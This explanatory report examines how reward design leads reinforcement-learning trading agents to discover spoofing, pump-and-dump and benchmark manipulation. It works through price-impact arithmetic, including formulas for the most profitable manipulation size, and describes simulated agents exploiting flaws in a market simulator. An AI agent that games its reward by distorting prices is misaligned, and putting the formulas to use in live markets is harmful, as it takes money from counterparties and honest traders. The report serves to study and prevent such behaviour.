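# Reward structures that lead reinforcement-learning traders to manipulate markets

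## How a learning trader is rewarded, and what counts as manipulation

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Over many repetitions, it shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Researchers have applied the method to financial markets for about twenty years, often to one of two tasks. In optimal execution, the agent has to buy or sell a fixed amount at the lowest possible cost. In market making, it offers to buy and sell at the same time and tries to earn the difference between the two prices. Other agents' only task is to make a profit.

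Market manipulation, broadly, is trading or placing orders to distort a price and gain from the distortion. A reinforcement-learning agent can learn to do this without being programmed to, because designers compute its reward from prices that its own orders can change. If the agent happens on actions that raise its reward by distorting the price, training will reinforce them. The evidence that this occurs comes almost entirely from models and simulated markets. Even a well-known early study of execution, published by Nevmyvaka and colleagues in 2006, was conducted on a year and a half of historical Nasdaq order data rather than in live trading, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

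### An order book in numbers

Most large exchanges run on a limit order book, the exchange's list of unfilled offers to buy and sell, sorted by price. A limit order specifies a quantity and the worst price the trader will accept. If nobody on the other side will trade at that price, the order waits in the book. A market order specifies only a quantity and trades at once at the best prices available. Waiting offers to buy are called bids, and waiting offers to sell are called asks. The gap between the highest bid and the lowest ask is the spread, and the point halfway between them is the mid-price.

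*Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments* (Coletta, Jerome and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. The highest bid is $98 and the lowest ask is $100, so the mid-price is $99. Sellers offer 20 shares at $100 and more than 20 at $101. A trader who places a market order for 40 shares buys 20 at $100 and 20 at $101, paying $4,020, or $100.50 a share on average. The lowest ask is now $101, and the mid-price has risen to $99.50.

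The buyer paid 50 cents a share more than the quoted price because the order was large. This extra execution cost is temporary impact, which does not affect later prices. The rise in the mid-price disappears if new sellers offer shares at $100. If other traders keep trading around the higher price, part of the rise remains, and that part is permanent impact.

A trader can also cancel a limit order at any time before somebody fills it, and traders do so routinely. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2019) examines one hour of historical order data in which traders submitted about 41,500 new limit orders and made about 38,800 full or partial cancellations. A cancelled order is therefore not a sign of wrongdoing by itself.

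### How the agent learns

The state is what the agent observes before it acts. In *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022), the state consists of a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent holds stock, whether it has unfilled orders, and whether selling now would meet its profit target. The available actions include buying at once, bidding slightly below the current price, selling, cancelling orders and doing nothing. The policy is the rule the agent has learned for choosing an action in each state.

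Training aims at the total reward over time, not at the next reward alone. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the agent maximizes the expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The choice of γ affects whether manipulation is worthwhile, because manipulation often loses money before it makes any. Suppose that pushing a price loses $20 now and earns $100 ten steps later. With γ = 0.9, the later gain is worth about $35 today, so the plan is worthwhile. With γ = 0.8, it is worth only about $11, and the agent does better to leave the price alone.

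Q-learning stores what the agent has learned in a table with a row for each state and a column for each action. Each cell holds an estimate, Q, of the discounted total reward that will follow if the agent takes that action in that state and then always chooses the action with the highest estimate. After every step, the algorithm moves the cell part of the way towards the reward just received plus γ times the highest value in the new state's row. A late profit therefore raises the cell for the profitable sale first, then the cells for the orders that led up to it. The agent also takes some actions at random, so it can find a sequence that nobody suggested to it. Byrd's full list of seven conditions and six actions would need only 128 rows and six columns. Exact prices and quantities would need a far larger table, and grouping them loses differences that may matter.

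DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) uses two neural networks instead of a table. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, designed it for actions on a continuous scale, such as how many shares to buy. The actor network takes in the state and outputs a quantity. The critic network takes in the state and that quantity and outputs an estimate of Q. According to *Reward Machines* (2020), training reduces the squared gap between the critic's estimate and a target, which is the reward just received plus γ times the estimated value of the next state and the actor's next choice. Training also shifts the actor's output towards quantities that the critic rates more highly. Slowly updated copies of the two networks supply the target, so it changes gradually.

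Neither method accounts for why a reward arrived, so a dollar earned from a good forecast has the same effect on training as a dollar earned from a price the agent moved itself.

### What a trading reward contains

An agent's account can have three parts: cash from completed trades, the value of the position it still holds, and the value of external holdings, meaning contracts outside the traded market whose value depends on a price formed in that market. At time t the account is worth

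Vₜ = cₜ + qₜpₜ + ψβₜ

where c is cash, q the number of shares held (negative if the agent has sold borrowed shares), p the current market price, ψ the size of the external holding and β the price on which that holding depends. A common reward is the change in V from one step to the next. Designers often leave out one or two of the terms, and the choice determines which prices the agent can gain by moving.

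Byrd's 2022 agent receives a reward equal to its gain or loss in dollars when it closes a position, and it pays a small charge for every request it sends to the exchange. A rise in the price of shares it still holds earns it nothing until it sells.

Rewards that include the open position give feedback at every step, which makes learning easier. They rely on mark-to-market, which means valuing a position at the current market price before it is sold. *Multi-Agent Market Simulation for Deep Reinforcement Learning with High-Frequency Historical Order Streams* (Byrd, 2025) uses the periodic change in the agent's marked portfolio. The reward depends on which price is used for marking. In the example above, the buyer's cash falls by $4,020 and the 40 shares are worth $3,980 at the new mid-price, so the purchase shows a loss of $40. Marked at the last trade price, it can show no loss, because some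 simulators record the average price of a multi-part purchase, here $100.50, as the last trade. Any shares the agent already held are also revalued at the new price.

The value of external holdings usually depends on a benchmark, a published price or rate that is computed from trades or quotes and that other contracts are tied to. One common formula is the volume-weighted average price (VWAP), the average trade price weighted by the quantity traded. In *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation*, Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman (2019) give one simulated trader a payoff equal to its surplus from trading plus ψ times the VWAP, so it gains from a higher benchmark when ψ is 40 and from a lower one when ψ is −40. They value the shares the trader holds at the end at an underlying value that no trade can affect, so it cannot gain by inflating the price used to value its own position.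 *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* extends the design to a trader that learns by deep reinforcement learning.

### Spoofing, pump-and-dump and benchmark manipulation

Spoofing is placing orders one intends to cancel, so that others misread supply or demand. If the highest bid in the order book is $98, a trader who already owns shares might place large buy orders at $97. Other traders see what looks like strong demand and raise their own bids, perhaps to $99. The spoofer sells to them at $99 and cancels the orders at $97. The traders who trusted the book lose money by paying too much. In Byrd's simulations, these were the traders that forecast prices from the balance of waiting orders. Buying, posting three bids, selling and then cancelling all three bids suggests spoofing, but the sequence is essential, because the same eight actions arranged differently may have an innocent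 explanation.

In a pump-and-dump, the trader pushes a price up while buying, then sells at the raised price. Whoever buys near the top loses money when the price falls back. The trader can also do the reverse, pushing the price down while selling borrowed shares, then buying them back at the lower price. The trades are real and leave a public record. Byrd cites work by Leangarun and colleagues in which a neural network given only completed trades could detect a pump-and-dump but not spoofing.

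Benchmark manipulation involves two markets. The trader holds contracts tied to a benchmark and trades in the market that feeds it during the fixing, the moment or window in which the benchmark is computed. These trades may well lose money, but gains on the contracts cover the loss. Those gains come from the parties on the other side of the contracts, who may never have traded in the market that feeds the benchmark. The scandal over LIBOR, an interest rate behind more than $300 trillion of loans, involved figures that banks reported themselves, but Shearer and colleagues note that benchmarks built from actual trades can be manipulated too. Manipulation can be attractive because the volume of contracts settled on a benchmark is often much larger than the volume of trading used to calculate it, so a small trade can shift the payoff on a large position (Zhang, 2019).

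US law usually requires intent as well. The Commodity Exchange Act, which governs futures and related contracts, describes spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer ...". According to *The Law Surrounding Spoofing in the Derivatives and Securities Markets*, a summary by the law firm Milbank, proving price manipulation under the same act has required showing that the accused could influence prices and specifically intended to, that artificial prices existed, and that the accused caused them. There are exceptions, such as the ban on reckless disregard for orderly trading in the closing period, which is in the statutory text set out in guidance from the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, 2013). Since it is unclear what intent would mean for a trained policy, "manipulative" here describes conduct and its effect, regardless of how a court would rule.

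Some researchers define manipulation more narrowly. Coletta and colleagues describe a simulated strategy that keeps a large buy order near the top of the book, gathers shares as the price rises and then sells at a profit. They say this is not market manipulation, because each order had a good chance of being filled and the strategy never cancelled one merely to escape a trade. Their test is whether a trader deceives others with sham orders. Judged by its conduct and effect, however, the strategy is a pump-and-dump.

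### Replayed prices and markets that react

An agent's training environment determines what it can learn about moving prices. The most common environment is a replay of historical data, also called a backtest. A literature search in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Market Making as a Stochastic Control* (2025) found that most of the market-making studies it covered used historical data, with agent-based simulations (artificial markets full of programmed traders) second. In the simplest replay, the agent trades at the recorded price and its orders have no effect on later prices, so it cannot learn that moving prices is profitable. Cho (2026), in *Adaptive Market Making using Reinforcement Learning in a Multi-Agent Market Simulation*, criticizes earlier work on learning market makers for assuming away market impact in this way. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto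 Markets*, warn that even a simulation that has correct timestamps and deducts costs can overstate attainable performance if it ignores market impact.

More careful replays run the agent's orders through a reconstructed order book together with the recorded ones. A large purchase then lifts the mid-price until the recorded sell orders arrive and fill the gap. Balch and colleagues placed market orders for twice the quantity available at the best price, 100 times on each side of the book. The price jumped and then drifted back towards its historical path. An agent might still profit from the brief jump if its reward values the position at that moment. But the agent cannot mislead anyone, because the traders behind the recorded orders had already made their decisions.

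Balch and colleagues then repeated the experiment in a market of 100 zero-intelligence traders, which submit randomized orders around their own valuations and largely ignore the order book. They ran each simulation twice with the same random numbers, once with the large order and once without. This time the price settled at a new level. The large order had removed the offers nearest the mid-price and changed how many shares the other traders held, which changed what they would pay for more. Some of them also accepted any displayed quote that was good enough. None of these effects required traders to believe that the large order carried information. An agent could learn to push the price in such a market, but it would have much less to gain from spoofing, which depends on traders who read the book and act on it. The choice of simulated traders thus limits which kinds of manipulation an agent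 can discover.

Both experiments ran on ABIDES, an open-source simulator in which traders and a simulated exchange communicate through timed messages. Byrd, Hybinette and Balch (*ABIDES*, 2019) built it so that a researcher can rerun the same trading day with only one order changed. In their own test, a buyer that did not learn raised the price with a single large purchase, and its average profit grew from $2,633 to $12,502 as the order got bigger.

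Byrd's 2025 simulator combines the two approaches. It replays the complete stream of Nasdaq orders from a given day. With no other traders added, this is a plain backtest. Byrd can also add traders that respond to the agent, some of which follow price trends or the balance of orders in the book. The recorded orders still arrive as they did on the day, so only part of the market reacts. *Right Place, Right Time* (Olby, Bacalum and colleagues, 2025) also uses a reactive simulator, to develop execution strategies. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) takes a third approach, with no other traders. A formula moves the price with each trade, so whether manipulation can be profitable depends on that formula.

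A simulated market can respond unrealistically to an agent's orders, and the agent will learn from those errors. Coletta and colleagues studied a simulator in which a neural network generates each new order from the recent state of the book. In real markets, a surplus of waiting buy orders tends to precede a price rise, and the network had learned to rely too heavily on this pattern. The researchers trained a market-making agent that could observe only its own inventory and the spread, and it learned to push the simulated price in its favor by posting large orders on one side of the book. They concluded that the agent was exploiting the model and had not found a strategy that would make money in a real market. The agent was rewarded for pushing the simulated price, but real traders might not have responded the same way. This is hard to check because, as Balch and colleagues point out, nobody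 can observe the same moment in a real market both with and without a given order.

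## When moving the price pays: the arithmetic of three rewards

Whether pushing a price is profitable depends on how the price responds to trades and on what the reward includes. If the price responds according to one simple formula and there are no other traders, the same purchases can lose money under one reward and make money under another.

### A price that moves in proportion to each trade

Tsaknaki and colleagues work with a version of the Almgren-Chriss model, a standard tool in research on optimal execution. Its linear form has two equations. Let vₜ be the number of units the trader buys at step t (negative for a sale) and Sₜ the market price after that trade. Then

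Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + θvₜ

S̃ₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + κvₜ

The first equation describes permanent impact. Every unit bought raises the market price by θ, and every unit sold lowers it by θ. In the second equation, S̃ₜ is the trade's price. A buyer pays κv more per unit than the price just before the trade, and a seller receives κv less. Random price changes average zero, so they do not affect the expected profits below.

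A round trip is a series of trades that starts and ends with no position. Just before trade t, the price equals the starting price plus θ times everything the trader has bought so far. The profit, cash received minus cash paid, is therefore

profit = −Σ vₜ [S₀ + θ(v₁ + … + vₜ₋₁) + κvₜ]

The trades of a round trip add up to zero, so the starting price S₀ drops out. What remains is −θ times the sum of the products of all pairs of trades, minus κ times the sum of the squared trades. The pairs are easy to eliminate. Squaring the total of all trades gives the sum of the squares plus twice the sum of the pairs, and the total is zero, so the pairs must add up to minus half the sum of the squares. This leaves

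profit = (θ/2 − κ) Σ vₜ²

The sum of squares is positive whenever the trader trades, so if κ is greater than θ/2, every round trip loses money, whatever the sequence, size or timing of its trades. Splitting an order into smaller pieces only reduces the loss.

The factor of one half comes from averaging the prices along the way. A purchase of v units moves the price from S to S + θv. If the trader paid every price in between, as a buyer does when working through the offers in an order book, the average would be S + θv/2. This is the case κ = θ/2, where the round trip breaks even. If κ were zero, the trader could buy ten units at the old price and sell them at the higher price created by the purchase.

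### One purchase under three rewards

The following example is original to this report, but it uses the same values as Tsaknaki and colleagues, θ = 0.0001 and κ = 0.0003. Since κ is six times θ/2, no round trip can be profitable. A trader buys 100 units in ten equal trades. Each trade raises the market price by 0.001, so the price ends 0.01 above where it began. The first ten units each cost 0.003 more than the starting price, and the last ten each cost 0.012 more. In total, the trader pays 0.75 more than 100 units would have cost at the starting price.

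Suppose first that the reward is plain trading profit. The trader sells the 100 units in ten equal trades, and the price falls back to its starting level. The sales bring in 0.25 more than the units were worth at the starting price, but the trader paid 0.75 more than that starting value to buy them, so it loses 0.50. The formula gives the same result. Twenty trades of ten units make the sum of squares 2,000, and −0.00025 × 2,000 = −0.50.

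If the reward includes the open position at its market price and the trader holds the units, they are worth 1.00 more than at the start and cost 0.75 more, so the account shows a gain of 0.25.

Finally, suppose the trader also has an external holding of 100 units, for example a contract that pays 100 times a benchmark. The benchmark is the market price just after the tenth purchase. The purchases raise the benchmark by 0.01, so the contract gains 1.00. The trader then sells back what it bought and loses 0.50 on the round trip, as before, which leaves a net gain of 0.50.

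The ten purchases are identical in all three cases, but an agent would learn to avoid them under the first reward and repeat them under the other two.

### Where the paper gain comes from

For a purchase of Q units in n equal trades, the marked gain is

θQ²/2 + (θ/2 − κ)Q²/n

The first term arises because the trader buys most of the units before the price reaches its final level but values all of them at that level. The second term is the execution loss, which shrinks as the trader splits the order into more trades. With the values above, five trades break even, six or more show a gain, and a single purchase of 100 units shows a loss of 2.00. This kind of reward therefore favors buying gradually. Doubling the quantity quadruples the gain. Marking at the price of the last trade, which is 0.012 above the start, would raise the gain from 0.25 to 0.45.

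When the trader sells, the gain disappears and the account falls from +0.25 to −0.50, a loss of 0.75. If the agent's reward at each step is the change in its marked account, and later rewards count in full, the rewards add up to the account's final value minus its initial value. An agent that must finish with no position then scores −0.50, as it would under plain trading profit, but one whose training episode ends while it still holds the units scores +0.25.

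Discounting can restore the incentive to move the price even when the agent has to sell. If γ = 0.9 and the agent waits ten steps between its last purchase and its first sale, the discounted rewards total about 0.11 during the purchases and about −0.07 during the sales. The plan therefore scores about +0.04, although it loses 0.50 in cash.

The treatment of the final position also matters in option pricing. *Asian option valuation under price impact* (2025) models a dealer whose trades move a stock's price, and it requires terminal liquidation rules that exclude profits generated solely by that impact. In the example here, a designer could meet that requirement by valuing the 100 units at what ten sales would bring in. The account would then show −0.50 as soon as the purchases were complete.

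### Any external holding makes some manipulation profitable

Let ψ be the size of the external holding. The trader buys Q units in n equal trades before the fixing and sells them in n equal trades afterwards. The purchases raise the benchmark by θQ, so the holding gains ψθQ. The sum of squares is 2Q²/n, so the round trip loses (2κ − θ)Q²/n. The net profit is

ψθQ − (2κ − θ)Q²/n

The gain is proportional to Q and the loss to Q². For a small enough Q the gain is always larger, however small ψ is and however far κ exceeds θ/2. If ψ is negative, the trader gains from a lower benchmark and does the same thing in reverse, selling before the fixing and buying back later. Setting the derivative with respect to Q to zero gives the best quantity and the best profit:

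Q* = nψθ / (2(2κ − θ))

best profit = nψ²θ² / (4(2κ − θ))

The best profit grows with the square of the holding. In the example, where n is 10 and ψ is 100, the best quantity is exactly 100 units and the best profit is 0.50. With a holding of 10 units, the trader would buy 10 and gain 0.005. With a holding of 1,000, the trader would buy 1,000 and gain 50. But with a holding of 100, buying more than 200 units costs more than it earns.

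Raising execution costs reduces the profit but never brings it to zero, whereas a cost proportional to quantity can eliminate it. Suppose that every unit traded also costs a fixed amount s, such as half the spread. Buying Q units and selling them back then costs an extra 2sQ, so the trader gains only if ψθ is greater than 2s. With s = 0.005, the external holding must exceed 100 units for manipulation to be profitable, and the trader in the example would do best to leave the price alone. The claim that every nonzero holding creates an incentive therefore holds only in a model without spreads or fees. In a market that has them, the holding must exceed a minimum size, above which the maximum profit still rises faster than the holding.

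The same charge has a weaker effect on a reward based on marked positions. It turns the paper gain on 100 units into a loss, but the gain grows with Q² and the charge only with Q. So with s = 0.005, buying more than 200 units in ten trades still produces a paper gain.

### Why the shape of price impact matters

A dynamic arbitrage is a round trip that is profitable on average purely because of the trader's own effect on the price. In *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*, Huberman and Stanzl (2004) modelled a trader who has no information about the asset but knows exactly how trades move its price. Other people's orders are random, and the price responds to an order of a given size in the same way every period. They proved that ruling out dynamic arbitrage under these conditions requires permanent price impact to be linear, meaning proportional to the size of the trade. Otherwise, a trader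 who can trade any quantity often enough will find a profitable round trip.

Their proof constructs the profitable trades. Suppose that buying q units raises the price by more than selling q units lowers it. The trader buys q units m times, then sells q units m times. The price difference accumulates with each matching purchase and sale and applies to a growing position, so the gain grows with m². Execution costs grow only with m, so the gain exceeds them when m is large enough.

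The same method works if impact is equal in both directions but not proportional to size. Many empirical studies find that impact is concave, meaning that a trade ten times as large moves the price by less than ten times as much. A trader can exploit this by buying in small pieces and selling in large ones, because small trades move the price more per unit.

In the running example, suppose that a trade of v units moves the price by 0.0001 times the square root of v, and that κ stays at 0.0003. The trader buys 100 units one at a time, and the price rises by 0.01. The trader then sells them in ten blocks of ten, and the price falls by only about 0.003. The round trip earns about 0.03 after execution costs. With proportional impact, the same trades would lose 0.275. Doubling the number of trades on both sides raises the profit to about 0.75. Tsaknaki and colleagues chose a concave formula to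 test whether a learning agent would discover this type of strategy.

Huberman and Stanzl use the term quasi-arbitrage for a sequence of round trips whose expected profit rises without limit, both in absolute terms and relative to its risk. Such a market has no best trade size, because a larger trade is always better. They do not regard such prices as viable.

When trades come in separate steps, linearity alone is not enough to rule out profitable manipulation. Huberman and Stanzl show that it is sufficient if buying and selling have symmetric effects and a trade's immediate effect on the price paid is at least half of its permanent effect (κ ≥ θ/2 in the notation above). The immediate effect may itself be nonlinear, so the result still holds when execution costs follow a realistic, complicated pattern.

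Gatheral (2010), in *No-dynamic-arbitrage and market impact*, started from the same principle, that round trips should not be profitable on average, and studied impact that fades over time. He found that the shape of the impact and the way it fades cannot be chosen separately. For example, the widely assumed exponential decay, in which impact loses the same fraction in every period, is compatible only with linear impact. For impact that does not fade, *Permanent market impact can be nonlinear* (2013) summarizes his result in continuous time as follows: linear permanent impact is both necessary and sufficient to exclude dynamic arbitrage. The size of execution costs is irrelevant there because a trader in continuous time splits each order into infinitely many tiny trades, so the θ/2 term, which comes from the size of individual trades, vanishes.

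This conflicts with the data, because the lasting impact of large orders usually looks more like a square root than a straight line. *Permanent market impact can be nonlinear* tries to recover a concave curve for large orders without creating an arbitrage. *A Generalized Langevin Model of Latent Liquidity and Concave Price Impact* (2026) instead keeps the price response proportional to net order flow and puts the nonlinearity in the orders that arrive to push the price back. Round trips then never have a negative cost, at least when costs are measured in log prices.

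Liquidity that changes over time can also break the symmetry. In an example from Huberman and Stanzl, each unit traded moves the price by 1 in the first two periods and by nothing in the third. Starting from a price of 10, a trader buys q units at 10 + q, buys q more at 10 + 2q, and sells all 2q units at 10 + 2q, for a profit of q². Impact is linear in every period, but the trader profits because the market is thin when they buy and deep when they sell. When trades have only permanent effects, a change from deep to thin gives no such opportunity.

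Huberman and Stanzl add that several published models of real price impact, if their estimates are taken literally, would allow manipulation. They suggest that real markets may be open to manipulation, or that the models may be wrong, for instance because they assume that impact is constant over time or treat temporary effects as permanent. The second possibility matters to anyone who trains an agent on a fitted formula, because the agent may learn to profit from a curve that the researcher chose for its fit to the data and never checked for profitable round trips.

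Even in a market where no round trip is profitable, an agent with a fixed amount to buy can lower its total cost by selling part of the time, which is called "transaction-triggered" manipulation. In the linear model, the agent has no reason to do this, because the extra cost of buying Q units is θQ²/2 + (κ − θ/2)Σvₜ², which is lowest when all the purchases are equal. *A Generalized Langevin Model of Latent Liquidity and Concave Price Impact* does not settle whether this manipulation is possible in its own setting.

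### The argument that manipulation deters itself

Daniel Fischel and David Ross made a similar case in words in *Should the Law Prohibit "Manipulation" in Financial Markets?* (1991). They argued that the law should not ban manipulation through real trades, partly because it cannot be expected to make money. Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg explain Fischel and Ross's reasoning and reply to it in *Stock Market Manipulation and Its Regulation* (2018).

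Fischel and Ross argued that buying shares in a large company should have little effect on the price, because the shares have close substitutes and holders will readily sell them and put the money into something similar. The price could still rise if other traders suspect that the buyer knows something. But when the buyer sells, the same traders will suspect bad news, and on average the price will fall back to where it was. The manipulator will have lost money by buying at the ask price and selling at the lower bid price. Anyone who tries this will eventually learn to stop. Fischel and Ross also worried that a ban would discourage legitimate trades, since an honest purchase and a manipulative one can look the same. An appeals court opinion published by FindLaw mentions the suggestion that manipulation defined only by a trader's purpose may deter itself.

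In the linear model, the liquidity argument is that θ is close to zero. Fox and colleagues answer that in an anonymous market any order might come from someone with better information, so trades generally move prices. Even a small θ would not remove the incentive that an external holding creates. The maximum profit depends on the product ψθ, so a holding ten times as large offsets an impact one tenth as strong, if execution costs stay about the same.

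The symmetry argument restates the round-trip formula. Buying and selling move the price equally, and execution costs money both ways, so the round trip loses money. Fischel and Ross are therefore right about an agent rewarded with plain trading profit in a market with constant, proportional impact. Their remark about learning also applies literally to this agent, because training would teach it to stop trying to manipulate the price.

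A reward based on marked positions violates a different assumption, that a trader gains nothing until the position is sold. The manipulator described by Fischel and Ross loses money when selling. That loss does not fully deter an agent that collects its reward before selling or discounts the later loss heavily enough. An external holding violates the assumption that the trader's only gains and losses come from the trades themselves. Fox and colleagues make this point about what they call open market manipulation with an external interest. With such an interest, manipulation can be profitable even if buying and selling move the price equally.

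Their example is the prosecution of the trader John Mulheren. Ivan Boesky and Carl Icahn held 6,715,700 shares of Gulf & Western, whose chairman had agreed to buy Boesky's shares back at the current exchange price. Boesky testified that he told Mulheren it would be great if the stock traded at $45. The next morning Mulheren's firm bought 75,000 shares, and the price rose from $44.75 to $45. Within ten minutes, Boesky and Icahn called to sell. The extra 25 cents a share brought them $1,678,925, while Mulheren's purchase was down $64,406 by the close. Their gain was 26 times his loss because they sold about 90 times as many shares as his firm bought. The case illustrates the arithmetic, but it is weaker evidence of Mulheren's intent. A jury convicted him, but the appeals court found the evidence as consistent with ordinary investment as with guilt, according to LSD.Law's *United States of America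 v. John A. Mulheren, Jr*.

Thel (1993), in *$850,000 in Six Minutes*, was the first to use the case against Fischel and Ross. Fox and colleagues consider this only a partial answer, because it does not show that manipulation can be profitable without a side deal. To profit from manipulation, an agent rewarded only for trading profit needs the price to respond more strongly to its purchases than to its sales, and it needs to know when this will happen. Fox and colleagues describe three such situations. In the first, an earnings announcement is approaching and other traders are unusually wary of anyone who may have inside information, so orders move the price more than they will afterwards. This is the thin-then-deep market of Huberman and Stanzl. In the second, many traders have left stop-loss orders, which trigger automatically at a set price, and a rising price sets off further purchases.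 In the third, the order book has few offers on one side, so a modest order moves the price a long way in that direction only.

Fox and colleagues are cautious about how often a manipulator can use these opportunities. Before an announcement, the manipulator may be trading against someone who knows the news, and may hold a large position when the price moves the wrong way. Stop-loss orders and many ordinary orders are hidden, so a trader has to probe the market with real trades to find them. Fox and colleagues cite research by Adam Clark-Joseph suggesting that such probing is common in commodity futures. A learning agent's random actions during training can serve as probes too.

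Fox and colleagues suggest that Gulf & Western could have made the deal effectively impossible to manipulate at a profit by using the VWAP over a whole day. The linear model supports a slightly weaker claim. If averaging means that the same purchases move the benchmark only a tenth as far, the best profit falls to a hundredth of its previous level. With a fixed charge per unit, the smallest holding that makes manipulation worthwhile becomes ten times as large, but a trader with a very large holding could still gain.

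### Fading impact, noise and other traders

In real markets, part of a trade's impact wears off. Suppose each trade's effect shrinks by a tenth at every step. The ten purchases then raise the benchmark by about 0.0065 instead of 0.01, and the external holding gains 0.65. The round trip loses about 0.85, because the price also falls as the impact of earlier purchases fades while the trader sells. The plan that earned 0.50 without this decay now loses about 0.19. A smaller trade is still profitable. Buying about 38 units in the same pattern yields a net gain of roughly 0.13, because the benefit is proportional to the quantity and the cost to its square. The paper gain on a marked position drops from 0.25 to about 0.04 and turns into a loss if the agent keeps holding.

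Random price changes don't alter these averages, but they make them hard to detect. The highest volatility that Tsaknaki and colleagues use, derived from Microsoft's share price, gives a typical random change of 0.0168 per step, which is more than the entire price rise caused by the ten purchases. In the original example, the benchmark plan's total reward would have an average of 0.50 and a standard deviation of about 8.8. An agent that repeated exactly this plan would need about 1,250 attempts before its average reward was two standard errors above zero. Manipulation can therefore be the best policy for a given reward, yet an agent may not find it in limited training.

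The model's largest omission is how other traders react. The formula applies the same rule to every trade, no matter who makes it or what came before. Traders who follow trends would join in after the first purchases and push the price further, which could make a plain round trip profitable even if each trade's direct impact were linear. Others might recognize the pattern and sell into the rise. Spoofing cannot occur in the model because it has no order book.

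## Rewards tied to a benchmark or fixing price

The linear model predicts that a trader with an external holding will push the benchmark, but it contains no other traders. Shearer and colleagues tested the same incentive in a simulated limit order book, where every trade needs someone on the other side. In their 2019 model, the manipulator follows a fixed rule. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* adds a manipulator trained by deep reinforcement learning. In both studies, the manipulator earns less from trading, but its external holding gains more than enough to make up the difference.

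### A market of eleven traders

The 2019 model has one security, ten background traders with no stake in the benchmark, and one manipulator. A run lasts 10,000 time steps. Each trader arrives at random, on average once every 200 steps, or about 50 times per run. On arrival, a background trader cancels any unfilled order and submits a new order for a single unit, which is equally likely to be a buy or a sell. No trader can own or owe more than ten units.

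A unit's value to a trader has two parts. The first is the security's underlying value at the end of the run, which fluctuates around 100,000 and which traders observe only with error. The second is private and differs from trader to trader, which gives them their reason to trade. In *A Financial Market Simulation Environment for Trading Agents Using Deep Reinforcement*, Mascioli, Gu and colleagues (2024) give a need for cash, attitudes to risk and other investments as reasons for such differences. In the 2019 model, private values typically lie about 2,200 above or below zero, and each extra unit is worth less to its owner than the one before.

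The background traders are zero-intelligence traders, which choose their desired profit at random. If a unit is worth 100,500 to one of them, it picks a profit between 0 and 1,000, say 400, and bids 100,100. It may accept a smaller profit if another trader is already offering to sell. For example, if it accepts 80% of its desired profit, it would buy at once at any price up to 100,180.

The benchmark is the volume-weighted average price (VWAP) of all trades in the run, which equals the average trade price because every trade is for one unit. If the benchmark rises 100 points, a manipulator with an external holding ψ of 40 gains 4,000, and one with ψ of −40 loses the same amount. The external holding is four times the largest position the manipulator can take in the market itself. That ratio is modest if, as Zhang notes, contracts are often far larger than the trading behind their benchmark.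 The average covers the whole run, so the manipulator cannot concentrate its trades in a short fixing window.

Shearer and colleagues ran the model in three environments. In the first, the underlying value changes little from step to step and traders observe it very inaccurately. In the third, it changes a lot and they observe it almost exactly. The second is in between. The results agree in direction across all three, but this is weaker evidence of robustness than it appears, because traders in every environment expect a final value close to 100,000 for almost the entire run. They know that the underlying value closes 5% of its gap to 100,000 at every step, so a deviation from 100,000 seen 100 steps before the end changes their estimate of the final value by less than 1% of the deviation's size.

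### The hand-coded manipulator

The manipulator starts from a zero-intelligence price and adds a fixed offset of 0, 500, 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 if ψ is positive, or subtracts it if ψ is negative. With an offset of 2,500, the bid of 100,100 in the example becomes 102,600. The unit is worth only 100,500 to the manipulator, so it could lose up to 2,100 on the purchase. Its sell orders are also 2,500 higher than usual, so fewer of them find a buyer, and it will probably end the run owning units.

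Overpaying for one unit is a poor way to move an average. In a run with 200 trades, a manipulator who pays 1,000 too much in one trade raises the benchmark by 5, and with ψ = 40 the external holding gains 200. At that ψ, the direct effect covers the cost only if the run has fewer than 40 trades.

The offset works in other ways too. Selling at a higher price raises both the benchmark and the manipulator's trading surplus, if a buyer accepts that price. A higher bid is also more likely to be filled, so the manipulator can make profitable purchases it would otherwise have missed. Each purchase may also remove a cheap sell order from the book, leaving a more expensive one for the next buyer.

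Every setting had an equilibrium in which the manipulator chose the offset of 2,500. It did better with this offset than with a smaller one, but doubling it to 5,000 brought no further gain. This fits the linear model, in which the cost of moving a benchmark eventually grows faster than the gain.

### Finding an equilibrium by simulation

Background traders might change their behavior in response to a manipulator. Shearer and colleagues therefore compared equilibria, in which no trader could gain by switching to another available strategy while the others kept theirs. They found the equilibria with empirical game-theoretic analysis, which estimates payoffs from simulations instead of deriving them from equations.

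Each background trader has five strategies, which differ only in the share of its desired profit, from 10% to 100%, that it will accept for an immediate trade. The manipulator also has five, one for each offset. The researchers simulate a combination of strategies and record the average payoffs. They then check whether any trader would gain by switching strategies and simulate the combinations that a switch would produce. They stop when they find a combination in which no trader gains from any switch they test.

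Single runs are noisy, so the researchers simulated each combination of strategies at least 50,000 times. Ten background traders can divide themselves among five strategies in 1,001 ways. With the manipulator's five offsets, there are 5,005 combinations, which would need at least 250 million runs. To avoid most of this work, the researchers used an approximation called deviation-preserving reduction, which models one background trader considering a switch and represents the other nine with three.

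An equilibrium found this way holds only for the strategies on the list. The list included no strategy that reacts to suspicious orders, and a background trader might do better with one. The manipulator could not react to the market either, and Shearer and colleagues say a more sophisticated manipulator might be more effective.

### Who gains and who loses

Manipulation raised the manipulator's total payoff but reduced its surplus from trading. Its total payoff had to rise because it could always have chosen an offset of zero. The background traders gained as a group because the manipulator bought from them at high prices or sold to them at low ones.

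Suppose the manipulator loses 50 in the market to gain 100 on a contract with one outside party. The background traders receive 30 of the 50.

| | Trading | Benchmark contract | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Manipulator | −50 | +100 | +50 |
| Background traders | +30 | 0 | +30 |
| Other party to the contract | 0 | −100 | −100 |
| Everyone | −20 | 0 | −20 |

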